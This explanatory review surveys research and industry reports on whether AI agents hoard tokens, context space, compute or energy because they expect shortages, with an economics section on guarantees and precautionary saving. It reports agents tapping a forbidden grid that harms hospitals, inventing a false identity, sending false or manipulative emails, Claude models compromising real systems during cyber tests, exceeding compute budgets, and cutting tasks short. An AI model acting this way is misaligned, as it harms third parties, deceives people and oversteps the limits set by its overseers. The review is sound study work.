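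These results are suggestive at best. Each combination of task and condition had only 5 or 10 runs, and the finding about planning comes from one of the five tasks. A program scored the answers by looking for expected features, so it could mark an answer correct even if the cap had cut it off. The experiment did not look inside the model, so it could not detect the "desperate" pattern, although the blogger presents the results as confirming that finding in everyday use.

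### Shorter reasoning with no budget in sight

Factors unrelated to any expected shortage may lead a model to do less reasoning late in a long session. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models the same problems with and without irrelevant material, such as long passages of Shakespeare or an earlier, unrelated question. They didn't mention a token budget.

All five models in the main test reasoned less when irrelevant material came first, with one small exception for Kimi K2 Thinking in one condition. The largest drop was 74%, when Gemini 3 Flash answered science questions after an unrelated one, and its accuracy barely changed. Accuracy fell more on olympiad mathematics. Qwen3.5-27B used about 28,800 reasoning tokens without added material and 16,400 when a passage of Shakespeare came before the problem, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%.

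Most of the lost reasoning was checking. Rodionov and colleagues looked more closely at another model, Qwen3-32B, and found that it reached its first candidate answer only slightly sooner but used 36% fewer tokens after that. They then took nearly finished pieces of reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with different amounts of irrelevant text in front. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it.

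The model also became more confident. Given the same partial reasoning, it reported the highest confidence level in 62% of cases without irrelevant text and in 90% with 16,000 tokens of it. If it had stopped early because it predicted running out of room, it might have done so while its confidence was still low. Even a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, though they would take up little of its context window.

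This is a serious rival explanation for any report that a model becomes hasty as its context fills. The blog experiment may be an example. After 15 earlier exchanges about coding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct code from a description in only 10% of runs, although the blogger said nothing about a budget. To attribute such haste to a forecast, an experimenter has to keep the context length constant and change only the budget information given to the model.

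### Newer models that manage their own context

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, a study from late 2026, Devoto, Vem and colleagues gave the newest models in these tests (GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5) control over what stayed in their context. A model could replace part of its history with a summary, which developers call compaction, and retrieve the original later. The researchers capped the context at between 8,000 and 512,000 tokens, and the models could see how full it was.

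Compaction frees space for later work but can lose details the model needs, so a model that compacts early is keeping space in reserve. The standard instructions told the models to consider compacting only once the context was 85% full. Devoto and colleagues then removed that advice.

| Model | Context cap (tokens) | First compaction with the advice | First compaction without it |
|---|---|---|---|
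| Kimi K3 | 128,000 | 84% full | 29% full |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 | 83% full | 40% full |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | Almost never compacted | 16% full |

GPT-6.1 Sol changed its timing less. Without the advice, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower at caps of 128,000 tokens and above than when the surrounding software compacted their history automatically. Claude Opus 5.5 showed no comparable loss, even though it kept the most space free.

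Devoto and colleagues call early compaction "context anxiety." In Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it is the closest thing to hoarding in these tests. Both models held more free space than they seemed to need, and their work apparently suffered. But nobody asked them how much space they expected to need, so a pessimistic forecast is only one possible cause. Models also find information more easily in a short history, which is a good reason to compact early. And Kimi K3's developers penalized it during training for exceeding a token budget, which may have taught it to use fewer tokens whether or not space is short. Both tests were small. One used 90 questions about government finances, and the other used 22 machine-learning competitions.

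Managing their own context helped models most when space was actually scarce. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56% of the finance questions when it managed its own context, compared with 21% under automatic compaction. When warned that a 64,000-token context was nearly full, Claude Opus 5.5 usually gave its answer and stopped, while the other three models usually compacted the context and kept working.

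### What a test of stockpiling would need

The models in these experiments abandoned tasks, compressed their work or used too many tokens. None stockpiled tokens for later, but they had no opportunity to. Unused tokens lost their value when a task ended, and space that a model freed in its context helped only with the rest of the same task. The models also had no way to acquire a larger budget. The same was true of the coin game that Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave to language models. An agent with a strong tendency to hoard would have looked normal in all of these tests, so they are not evidence for or against the claim that pessimism causes stockpiling.

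A direct test could give two copies of an agent the database job and the same records, which show that 500,000 tokens have arrived every morning for a year. One copy would also see an unsupported rumor that only 100,000 will arrive tomorrow. Unspent tokens would carry over, and each agent could return unwanted tokens to a shared pool.

As in the original example, an agent that trusts the records can return 700,000 of its million tokens, while one that fully believes the rumor has reason to keep 400,000 of those 700,000. Before each copy decides what to keep, the experimenter would also ask it how many tokens it expects tomorrow, which would avoid the timing problem in the Tower of Hanoi study. A third copy could see the rumor but learn that unspent tokens expire overnight. If it kept 400,000 tokens anyway, its saving would be a habit rather than a response to its forecast.

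## Simulated economies and shared supplies

Tests of token budgets gave language models nothing to stockpile. In simulated towns, markets and power networks, agents can stockpile because they can keep what they earn or take more than they need. In most of these experiments, researchers create present scarcity by reducing what agents hold or what is available in each round. The claim about pessimism concerns expected scarcity, which is a belief about what agents will have later. An agent's current supply does not determine this belief. For example, an agent with a full battery may expect a blackout.

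### A town of 100 agents

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 agents in a simulated lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could set. Each agent had a wallet and a bank account. In nine two-week runs, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents at the 24th simulated hour.

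When the runs ended 311 hours later, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money. A second measure compared purchases after the grant. Recipients spent an average of 2,096 rupees and the other agents spent 1,896, a difference of 200 rupees, or 4% of the grant. Neither estimate of the spending caused by the grant was statistically distinguishable from zero. Human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall, and Regmi and colleagues conclude that their agents are savers.

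That doesn't show that the agents were pessimistic. The researchers describe no warning of a shortage, and they did not ask the agents what they expected to earn. The agents may just have had little reason to spend. They had no score to raise, and judging by the other agents' purchases, an agent spent about 146 rupees a day. Median wealth in ordinary runs of the town was about 24,300 rupees, enough for more than five months at that rate. The runs were also so short that an agent planning to spread the grant evenly over six months would have spent only 7% of it by the end.

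Another likely explanation is that the agents rarely used the economic controls they had. When tourists arrived twelve times as often, businesses took in 4.6 times as much revenue, yet owners changed only about 0.3% of menu prices, and total wages hardly changed. In a typical run, about 18 of the agents' roughly 28,000 tool calls set a price. An agent this passive will keep a windfall by default, whatever it expects. The windfall test suggested by Kaplowitz's work can't show that pessimism is the cause, because a consumer with nothing to buy would also keep a windfall.

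The choice of model may matter too. Every grant run used the open model Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers replaced it with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in ordinary runs, median wealth fell by 23% and agents moved up and down the wealth ranking much more. Nobody repeated the grant with the second model, so the thrift could come from Qwen or from the town. Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on the economy, although that comparison used only six matched pairs of runs.

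### Draining a shared reserve

Agents that share a renewable supply can create their own shortage by overusing it. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource they managed together. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) examines when such overuse begins and whether the agents could have avoided it.

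In the simulation, four copies of one model each run a household that produces some of its own electricity. Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night, 3 of which it can switch off, and has 7.25 kWh left over from the day. It can store this surplus in its own 10 kWh battery or add it to a shared reserve. If it stores everything and switches nothing off, it will usually need another 2.75 kWh a night from the reserve, or 11 kWh for the group if all four households do the same. Any electricity the reserve can't supply has to come from the expensive public grid.

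The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts with 30. It refills each day by

*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*),

where *S* is the energy in the reserve, *K* is its capacity and *r* is the refill rate. The refill is largest when the reserve is half full, at *rK*/4. The researchers varied *r* and kept everything else the same.

The prompt told each agent to keep its own electricity running for as long as the simulation lasted and warned that heavy use would reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone. Agents could see the reserve's current level and next refill, but they received no information about later rounds, including that there would be 24. They could not communicate. The table gives the reserve's average shortfall below half full.

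| Largest daily refill (the group needs 11 kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

In the scarcest condition, 29 of the 30 runs emptied the reserve or came within half a kilowatt-hour of doing so. Most of the cost came in the second half of the run, when households had to buy from the grid.

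The agents couldn't stockpile energy from the reserve, because the rules capped each request at the household's unmet need for that night. The cap also makes the zeros in the table less impressive, since the group could hardly overdraw a reserve that refilled as fast as the rules let the agents use it. When the refill was smaller, the agents still met most of the night's demand and let the reserve fall.

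An agent that expected a shortage and cared about later nights would have had a reason to cut back. In the scarcest condition, the reserve would have held roughly steady if each household had cut its use by only about half a kilowatt-hour a night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they gave each round 95% of the weight of the round before. At 90% they would drain it, much as the models did. The models therefore behaved as if they cared too little about the future, although the researchers stress that poor planning, misunderstanding the refill or failing to coordinate could produce the same behavior.

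Draining the reserve was also less clearly a mistake over 24 nights than it would be over a longer run. To hold it steady, the agents would have had to switch off about 44 kWh in total, which the researchers score as equivalent to buying 22 kWh from the grid. On average, the GPT groups bought 17 kWh, the Grok groups 28 and the Gemini groups 40, in addition to whatever they switched off. But the agents didn't know when the run would end, and an empty reserve does more damage the longer the run continues.

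Pessimism could still explain the overuse, because an agent that expects the other three to drain the reserve has little reason to leave energy in it, like Marshall's peasant who expects to lose his savings. The agents wrote a short justification for each decision, but the researchers based their analysis on the reserve's level and did not ask for forecasts. Poor planning seems to explain much of the overuse, at least for Gemini. With more reasoning effort, Gemini's average shortfall in the scarcest condition fell from 46% to 10%, while GPT and Grok did not improve.

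### Taking power that nobody needed

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, let agents store as much power as they could get. Each of four copies of a model needed about 12.5 units of power to survive the required 13 turns. An agent could draw up to 5 units a turn from a shared battery, or 10 units at a time from a city power grid. The grid never ran out, but according to the prompt, it supplied hospitals and homes, and using it harmed people and was forbidden. Agents had to spend turns moving between the battery and the grid.

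The agents knew the number of rounds but received no forecast of supply. The researchers varied only the starting stocks. The averages they report are enough to calculate how much power each group acquired in total.

| Power at the start | What the group needed | o4-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen 2.5 72B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per agent, 30 in the battery | 50 | 296 | 277 | 227 | 33 |
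| 15 per agent, 15 in the battery | 50 | 323 | 358 | 291 | 24 |
| 10 per agent, 10 in the battery | 50 | 352 | 370 | 323 | 11 |

In the first row, the four agents already held 120 units and needed 50. The o4-mini agents took another 296, nearly all from the forbidden grid, which no accurate forecast could have justified. The prompt said that using the grid hurt people, so this fits the definition of hoarding better than anything else in these simulations. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which hardly ever used the grid, emptied a battery that none of its agents needed.

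Scarcity led some models to take more. Qwen's use of the grid rose from about 20 taps per run with the largest starting stocks to 31 with the smallest, and five of the eleven models tested changed their behavior significantly. Because a smaller starting stock leaves an agent with less power now and a bigger gap to fill later, the comparison can't separate a reaction to present shortage from a reaction to expected shortage.

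The agents' written reasoning hints at pessimism about their needs. On turn 5 of one run, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent with 16 units called its supply "dangerously low", although it would use at most nine more units, one in each remaining turn. The published prompt doesn't state that rate, but an agent could learn it by watching its own balance. But Mohammadi and Yavari chose the excerpt as an illustration, and the agent may have been justifying something it was going to do anyway. The prompt also described the goal as surviving "by maintaining your personal power", which an agent could take as an instruction to keep its level high.

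A further experiment suggests that most of the taking did not depend on need. The researchers added a system that told agents they felt strong guilt after tapping the grid and satisfaction after cooperating. With the smallest starting stocks, this reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the grid from 36 taps per run to about 8, even though the agents' supplies and needs were the same. If a real or imagined shortage had been the main cause, the message about guilt should have had less effect, although it could also have overridden a fear of running out.

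Agents run by the more scrupulous models died because they failed to coordinate. With the smallest stocks, each agent was 2.5 units short and the battery held exactly 10, so equal shares would have saved all four, but only 45% of the Claude agents survived. If two agents each drew the maximum of 5 units, nothing would be left for the other two, and the survival rate would be 50%. Agents could still have saved others by giving them power, but most models almost never did.

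### Low stock in simulated businesses

In a competitive market, an agent that runs short can try to get goods from its rivals. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents could store cash and goods, order from suppliers, and transfer money or products to one another. They started with $500, and the simulation shut down any business that failed to pay its $2 daily fee for ten days in a row. A language-model judge, aided by checks against the simulation's records, flagged 12.6% of the emails for false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats.

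When an agent's inventory was in the lowest quarter for that run, the odds that its email was misleading or otherwise improper were 1.58 times as high. For an email with an average chance of 12.6%, that would raise the chance to about 19%. The result depends on the judge. Two replacement judges from other companies gave odds ratios of 1.36 and 1.31, neither statistically distinguishable from no effect. For emails on which all three judges agreed, the ratio was 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.70. The link remained under a majority vote of the judges, so it is weak but not refuted.

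Falling revenue is closer to a reason to expect a shortage than to a present shortage such as low inventory. It had no detectable link with improper emails (odds ratio 0.85), but the interval, 0.28 to 2.45, is too wide to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

Li and colleagues can't tell whether agents with little stock made false claims to obtain goods or just checked their facts less carefully. Carelessness is plausible because most false claims concerned past payments or deliveries, and agents seldom looked up the facts immediately before writing. Some of the sender's reasoning was available for 218 flagged emails, and it confirmed an improper intention in 33 of them. Because the study measured what agents wrote, it also can't show whether they held more stock than they needed.

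Excess ordering appears in another simulation, apparently because of bad accounting. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), language models played the Beer Distribution Game, a classic exercise in supply management. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order from the next stage up the chain, and pay for both leftover stock and unfilled orders. The agents knew that customer demand in each round was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 8 units. Their orders still became more erratic further up the chain, with the variance rising by 74–82%.

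Human buyers sometimes inflate their orders because they expect a supplier to ration them. Jiang and colleagues instead blame short-sighted ordering that gives too little weight to goods already on the way. Suppose an agent expects to need 12 units and has 4 on the shelf and 8 in transit. It doesn't need to order anything, but if it ignores the goods in transit, it will order 8 more. In terms of *R* = max(0, *N* − *A*), it has underestimated *A*, the amount it will receive. This is in effect a pessimistic resource forecast, even though the agent has been given no reason to expect a shortage.

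The agents' orders varied less when the researchers showed them the stocks and unfilled orders at the other stages. For DeepSeek-V3, the median variance fell from 18.7 to 11.1. The median variance also fell in the three other setups they tested, two of which used models with stronger reasoning.

### Capacity left unused

When agents have nothing to store, a mistaken belief that a supply is unavailable can lead them to leave it unused. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each of 16 agents one job and four rounds to finish it on either of two servers. Server B could handle two jobs a round. Server A was down at first but could handle six a round once it recovered. The agents' status report was always two rounds old, so it still listed A as unavailable after it had recovered.

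In one test, the researchers sent every unfinished job to B for the first two rounds, then let the 12 remaining agents choose. Under the basic instructions, with or without a reminder that the report was old, none chose A in 1,152 decisions. These agents were wrong but not unreasonable, since nobody had told them that a failed server could recover. Other groups read 69 more words explaining that A might come back. When they also had a detailed status report, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A 99% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did so 58% of the time. With a shorter report, both chose A only about 1% of the time, so how the researchers presented the evidence mattered as much as the evidence itself.

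This comes close to changing only the forecast. The agents had the same jobs, history and real capacity, and differed only in what they had been told about A. Their false belief sent too many jobs to B and left A idle, but they could not hoard because they had no way to save capacity for later or reserve it in advance.

Correcting the belief created a different problem. In a later test, nine agents with unfinished jobs saw a record showing that A had just completed a job. Four of the five models tested sent almost every job to A, which could take only six, and left B idle. Sending seven jobs to A and two to B would have completed eight. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favored B and completed even fewer.

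Ezaki and colleagues traced this to agents with identical information making the same choice. Telling Haiku and Luna how many other agents were waiting did not fix the problem. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised the average number of completed jobs from 6 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from about 5 to 7.25 for Gemini. When all nine agents received the same number, Sol did worse than with no number. An accurate shared forecast can therefore lead a group to waste capacity, even if no member takes more than it needs.

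### Separating present from expected shortage

Agents respond to a present shortage in different ways. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents gain energy by doing jobs and use some of it to decide what to do. When the researchers halved the number of jobs from 12 to 6 a round, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but the three small models stayed active through every round. Two of the small models also became more efficient when the agents worked cooperatively. The researchers cautiously suggest that the shorter list made the best jobs easier to find.

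An informal trial illustrates how an agent with very few resources might respond. In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Chopra told two agents that they would "die" if they ran out of tokens and that every $100 they earned would buy a million more. One agent believed it had 10,000 tokens left and the other a million. Another language model simulated the internet, so neither agent could do real harm.

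The agent with fewer tokens often reasoned about its budget, combined tool calls to save tokens and dropped plans it thought would take too many. It also refused to cheat. The agent with more tokens explored more, and when a website asked for its real identity, it invented a name, birth date and address. Neither earned anything. The agent with more tokens behaved worse, but Chopra compared only one run of each, and both agents suspected they were in a simulation. The other agent may also have had too few tokens to get into much trouble.

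Like the other experiments, this trial changed the actual supply as well as the forecast. Agents that start with less have less to use now and more reason to expect a shortage later. A slower refill reduces the next supply and later ones.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Did it change present supply? | Did it give a reason to expect a different supply later? | Could agents save for later? |
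|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regmi and colleagues | A cash grant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | The refill rate | Yes | Yes | Only in small private batteries |
| Mohammadi and Yavari | Starting power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ezaki and colleagues | An explanation that a server might recover | No | Yes | No |
| Chopra | The stated token balance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No published experiment with language models appears to have let agents save and changed only what they expect to receive later, keeping their stock and needs fixed. The test that falsely warned Claude Sonnet 4.5 it had 500 tokens left came close, but the warning was about its current budget, and the model could not save tokens for another task.

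The nearest equivalent is Kaplowitz's calculation for consumers who come to expect more unemployment while their wealth and current income stay the same. Those consumers are prudent and plan perfectly by assumption, so their extra saving follows from the model's design. No one has tested whether language-model agents would do the same.

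## Reports from agents in use

In September 2025 Cognition rebuilt its commercial coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) reports that the model sometimes hurried to finish because it underestimated how much of its context window remained. This pessimistic forecast arose under the product's own limits, not in an experiment.

### Devin's early finishes

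Cognition called Sonnet 4.5 the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the window filled, the model began summarizing its progress unprompted and settled more quickly on fixes that would close the task. When it believed the window was nearly full, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even if it had plenty of room. This is the "context anxiety" that Igbinedion and colleagues later measured in puzzles. The model's estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. (In the laboratory test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error ran the other way.)

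The model also ran many tool calls at once early in a session and became more cautious near the limit, which is a form of economizing. But as space ran short it wrote more notes to itself, and in some cases it spent more tokens on summaries than on the problem, which doesn't conserve them. The notes were a kind of reserve of information, but not a very good one. The model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and Devin performed worse when Cognition switched off its own memory software and relied on the notes alone.

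Cognition first told the model at the start of the prompt not to wrap up early. When that wasn't enough, it added a reminder at the end. It then turned on a trial feature that extended the context window to a million tokens, while capping actual use at 200,000. This worked better than Cognition expected. The model behaved as if it had plenty of space and stopped taking shortcuts.

Suppose Devin has used 150,000 tokens. It has 50,000 left, but the model's forecast, based on the larger window, is 850,000. The trick replaces a forecast that is too low with one that is much too high. This is safe only if Devin's software summarizes the session before the cap, because the model no longer has a reason to prepare for reaching it.

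The remedy also gives some evidence about the cause. It changed how much room the model had reason to expect but not how much text Devin's window could hold, so the shorter reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues found in long contexts should have persisted. The forecast therefore probably caused at least part of the hurry.

The evidence is thin, however. Cognition published no trial numbers for the remedy, and the two settings may have differed in other ways. It reported that the new Devin was twice as fast and scored 12% better on an in-house test, but those figures cover the new model and the whole redesign. Fortune (2025) repeated Cognition's account a week later.

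### What developers tell agents about their limits

Sonnet 4.5 didn't have to guess how much context it had left, because Anthropic automatically gives it and Claude Haiku 4.5 the size of their context window with every request and the number of tokens remaining after each tool call. An update might show 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 left. Anthropic presented this feature as a way for the model to manage its context more effectively.

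The feature makes Cognition's finding about low estimates puzzling, because a model that repeated the latest count would have been nearly right. Cognition offers no explanation. But the feature may explain how the remedy worked. The total that the model receives matches the window available to the request, so turning on the larger window probably changed that total.

No other Claude model receives these automatic counts. For most newer Claude models, developers can instead turn on a task budget, which shows the model a running countdown so it can pace itself and finish gracefully. Anthropic describes the budget as a hint that the model may occasionally exceed. Each new request from the user starts a fresh budget, so an agent gains nothing by saving tokens for the next job.

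The countdown can mislead an agent because it currently includes tokens from earlier exchanges that remain in the context. If the first job used 60,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget, the second job should start with the full 100,000, but its countdown could start near 40,000. An agent that conserved tokens in response would be reasoning correctly from a wrong figure, so retraining it to be less pessimistic would be the wrong fix.

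A full context window also matters less now that Anthropic's software can summarize long conversations automatically. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to tell the model when this will happen, because otherwise it may try to wrap up as the window fills. The suggested prompt also includes an instruction to save progress first. Unlike Cognition's trick, this corrects the model's forecast with a true statement.

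Writing for Anthropic, Prithvi Rajasekaran describes a system for building applications over several hours. Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety was so strong in this system that summarizing alone wasn't enough. The system needed full resets, which clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a written handover from the old one. The resets solved the problem but made each run slower and more complicated, and used extra tokens.

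Summarizing frees space in the context window, so a model that responded only to the remaining space should have rushed less afterward. Perhaps it did, then started rushing again each time the window refilled. It may also have been reacting to signs of a long session, such as the summary itself, in which case a more accurate count of the remaining space would not have helped.

### Whether newer models still stop early

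Rajasekaran writes that Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior on its own", so he could drop the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the stronger claim that with Opus 4.5 "the behavior was gone." Neither account gives figures. Opus 4.5 also isn't among the models that automatically receive a count of how much room they have left, which may be part of the reason it stopped hurrying.

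Experience with a later model fits that explanation. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarize and hand over, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the software around the model shows it a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding the count where possible, and otherwise telling the model that it has ample context left.

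Anthropic also offers task budgets for Fable 5, which display a countdown of the remaining tokens. A countdown is useful when the tokens will run out, but it can mislead the agent when the software is about to free up more space. If a developer leaves the reassurance about space in the prompt when space is short, the agent gets no warning and may hit the limit in the middle of its work.

Some early stops don't involve a forecast. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that this model sometimes describes its next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for work the user has already requested. The recommended instructions include the line "Do not stop because the context or session is long." However, Anthropic credits much of the instructions' effect to their opening sentence, which tells the model that it is working autonomously. This suggests that many of these stops have more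 to do with waiting for a person than with saving tokens.

Some users now report the opposite tendency. Haoxing Du wrote online that Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model that seemed biased toward never stopping. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, says he told Fable 5 to keep working until he woke up, and found that it had made progress for eight hours. He says earlier agents stayed on task for an hour at most. The article is a customer story that promotes the model, and it doesn't mention context limits. Still, agents that rarely stop can leave others short of compute without hoarding any.

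### Agents that took or kept resources

Devin had a pessimistic forecast but did not stockpile tokens or compute. In other cases, agents took or kept more than their share, but the accounts don't show that they expected a shortage.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, tested agents on a job based on a real project at a large company. The agents questioned a simulated customer, then trained a model to turn plain-language questions into database queries. In one case they leased three GPUs although their allocation was one. The agents also underused their compute budgets. Liu and colleagues attribute the problems to poor coordination between planning, execution and evaluation. A buyer who feared losing access might also lease extra GPUs, but Liu and colleagues do not report that the agents expected GPUs to become scarce.

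In *RSIGym*, one run with Claude Opus 5 used model access outside its budget, and the researchers stopped it. Nothing in their account suggests that the agent expected to run short. The six models in the main experiment spent between 6.5% and 83.3% of their total budgets, so money was not generally tight either.

In the most serious cases, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), one model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others and compromised one company's application. It stopped after determining that it was in an unrelated cloud account.

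These models gained access they should not have had, apparently to complete their assigned tests. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes Anthropic, which attributed the incidents to weak operational security, motivated reasoning and "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Axios also concluded that the models in these incidents, and in a similar one at OpenAI, stayed focused on their assigned tests. The models were responding to a present obstacle, a target they could not reach, and none of these accounts mentions an expected shortage.

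None of these cases links a forecast of future shortage to stockpiling. They don't rule this out, because an agent may not write down its reasons and few of the investigators were looking for such a link.

### Why hoarding would be hard to spot

Reports on agents in use rarely let readers compare agents that expected a shortage with similar agents that didn't. Companies tend to write about behavior that surprised them or caused harm, so they probably won't report an agent that reserves one GPU too many.

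Anthropic's review of the cybersecurity incidents was a more systematic search. Anthropic first examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. After a fourth incident came to light, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. But the scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, so it would have missed an agent that kept too many GPUs inside the company's own network.

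Records of GPU use can mislead about whether agents are hoarding, as they can for companies that hold idle GPUs. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day campaign in which agents trained models on a shared group of GPUs. Their jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the 3,315 available GPU-hours, but the GPUs were computing for only about 75%. The difference of roughly 600 GPU-hours could look like hoarding, but GPUs were nearly idle for 155 GPU-hours while a training step waited for the longest answer in its batch, and jobs spent about 90 more starting up. Idle GPUs waited for an agent's next decision less than 1% of the time. Records could also hide hoarding, because an agent that ran a pointless job to avoid losing its GPU would appear to be doing useful work.

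Poor scheduling can leave GPUs idle too. *ComputeWise* (2026) gave agents research questions and a few simulated GPUs, then compared the time they took with that of a careful schedule. One run in four took at least twice as long, and one in fourteen took more than four times as long. Idle GPUs caused some of this delay. When the agents wrote a plan and ordinary code then started and stopped the jobs, the extra time fell by more than 80% across five models. This suggests that the agents were mostly scheduling badly, but the code would also have prevented deliberate hoarding, because it took control of the GPUs away from them.

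Operators could separate these explanations by recording what each agent expects to receive, as well as what it holds and uses. The *Athanor* campaign offered an opportunity to do this when the platform took back three of the campaign's four groups of GPUs, at hours 46, 70 and 94. An operator planning such a withdrawal could warn a random subset of the agents and check whether they held on to more GPUs than the others in the hours before it.

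## Whether budget guarantees would reduce hoarding

If pessimism makes an agent hoard, a developer could try to remove the cause with a budget guarantee, a commitment that the agent will have at least a stated amount of a resource later. In the two-period saving model, such a guarantee usually shrinks the agent's reserve, but how much depends on what the developer promises and how far the agent trusts the promise.

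### What a promise does to saving

The log-utility agent has 100 units today and expects an even chance of receiving 20 or 100 tomorrow, so it saves about 29. The developer could insure it by adding 40 units to an allocation of 20 and taking 40 from an allocation of 100. The agent is then certain to receive 60 and saves 20. The developer could instead promise a floor of 60, raising smaller allocations to that level and leaving larger ones unchanged.

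| What the agent expects tomorrow | Average | Saving today |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or 100, with no guarantee | 60 | 29 |
| 60 for certain, through insurance | 60 | 20 |
| 60 or 100, with a floor it fully trusts | 80 | 12 |
| The same floor, with a 90% chance that the developer honors it | 78 | 15 |
| The same floor, with a 50% chance that the developer honors it | 70 | 23 |

The floor reduces saving more than the insurance does, partly because it adds resources. An agent certain of having 80 units would save 10, so 10 units of the 17-unit drop come from the higher average and 7 from the lower uncertainty.

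Halving an agent's trust in the guarantee reduces the effect by well over half. An agent that gives the floor a 50% chance of being honored cuts its reserve by 6 units, compared with 17 under full trust. It still saves 8 units as a precaution, compared with 9 when it had no guarantee, because the worst outcome is still possible.

A floor also limits how much an agent oversaves because of a bad forecast. The agent that mistook a 10% chance of receiving 20 units for a 50% chance saved 18 units too many. With a floor of 60, it saves 12 units when it should save 3, an excess of 9. The developer has to provide 4 extra units on average, since the floor adds 40 units one time in ten.

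A budget guarantee can instead increase saving by agents that get no credit for partial work. The agent with a separate 80-unit job each day saved nothing when it expected a budget of 20 or 100. With a guaranteed minimum of 60, it has reason to save 20, because the two together cover the next job. This reserve is justified, so it isn't hoarding. A minimum of 80 would cover the job without any reserve, and saving would fall back to 0.

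An agent that buys early because its supply might close will wait only if it trusts a guarantee enough. In the earlier example, the agent bought a unit in advance if it put the chance of closure above 10%. If it thinks closure is 30% likely and is promised access tomorrow at the same price, it will wait only if it believes the promise is more than two-thirds likely to hold.

### Social insurance and household saving

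Governments have run something like this experiment on people. In 1995 the economists Glenn Hubbard, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes argued that US welfare programs discourage low-income households from saving by paying only people with few assets. Savings then protect a household less, since they reduce the help it can get.

The same rule would lead the log-utility agent to save nothing. Suppose the developer promises to bring the agent's total tomorrow, including its savings, up to 60. In the bad case, any reserve below 40 would only replace units the developer would have supplied. The agent would also have a reason to hide any reserve, because reporting it would reduce what the developer supplies.

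Unemployment insurance gives more direct evidence, because US states replace different shares of a worker's lost wages. *Unemployment insurance and precautionary saving* (Engen and Gruber, 2001) compared these replacement rates with the financial assets that households reported in a national survey. It estimated that halving the replacement rate would raise the average worker's financial assets by 14%, or $241. The effect was stronger for people at higher risk of unemployment and weaker for older workers, as the paper's model of precautionary saving predicted. An earlier version of the paper estimated that a replacement rate 10 percentage points higher lowered financial assets by 1.4% to 5.6%.

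These effects are modest, and a later study casts doubt on them. *Precautionary Savings and Stabilization Policy in a Present-Biased Economy* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2022) repeated the analysis with more data and newer methods and found a small effect, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, cutting the replacement rate by 10 percentage points would raise cash and similar assets by 0.48% of annual income, or $240 for a household earning $50,000. The data are inconsistent with a standard saving model, which predicted 0.64%.

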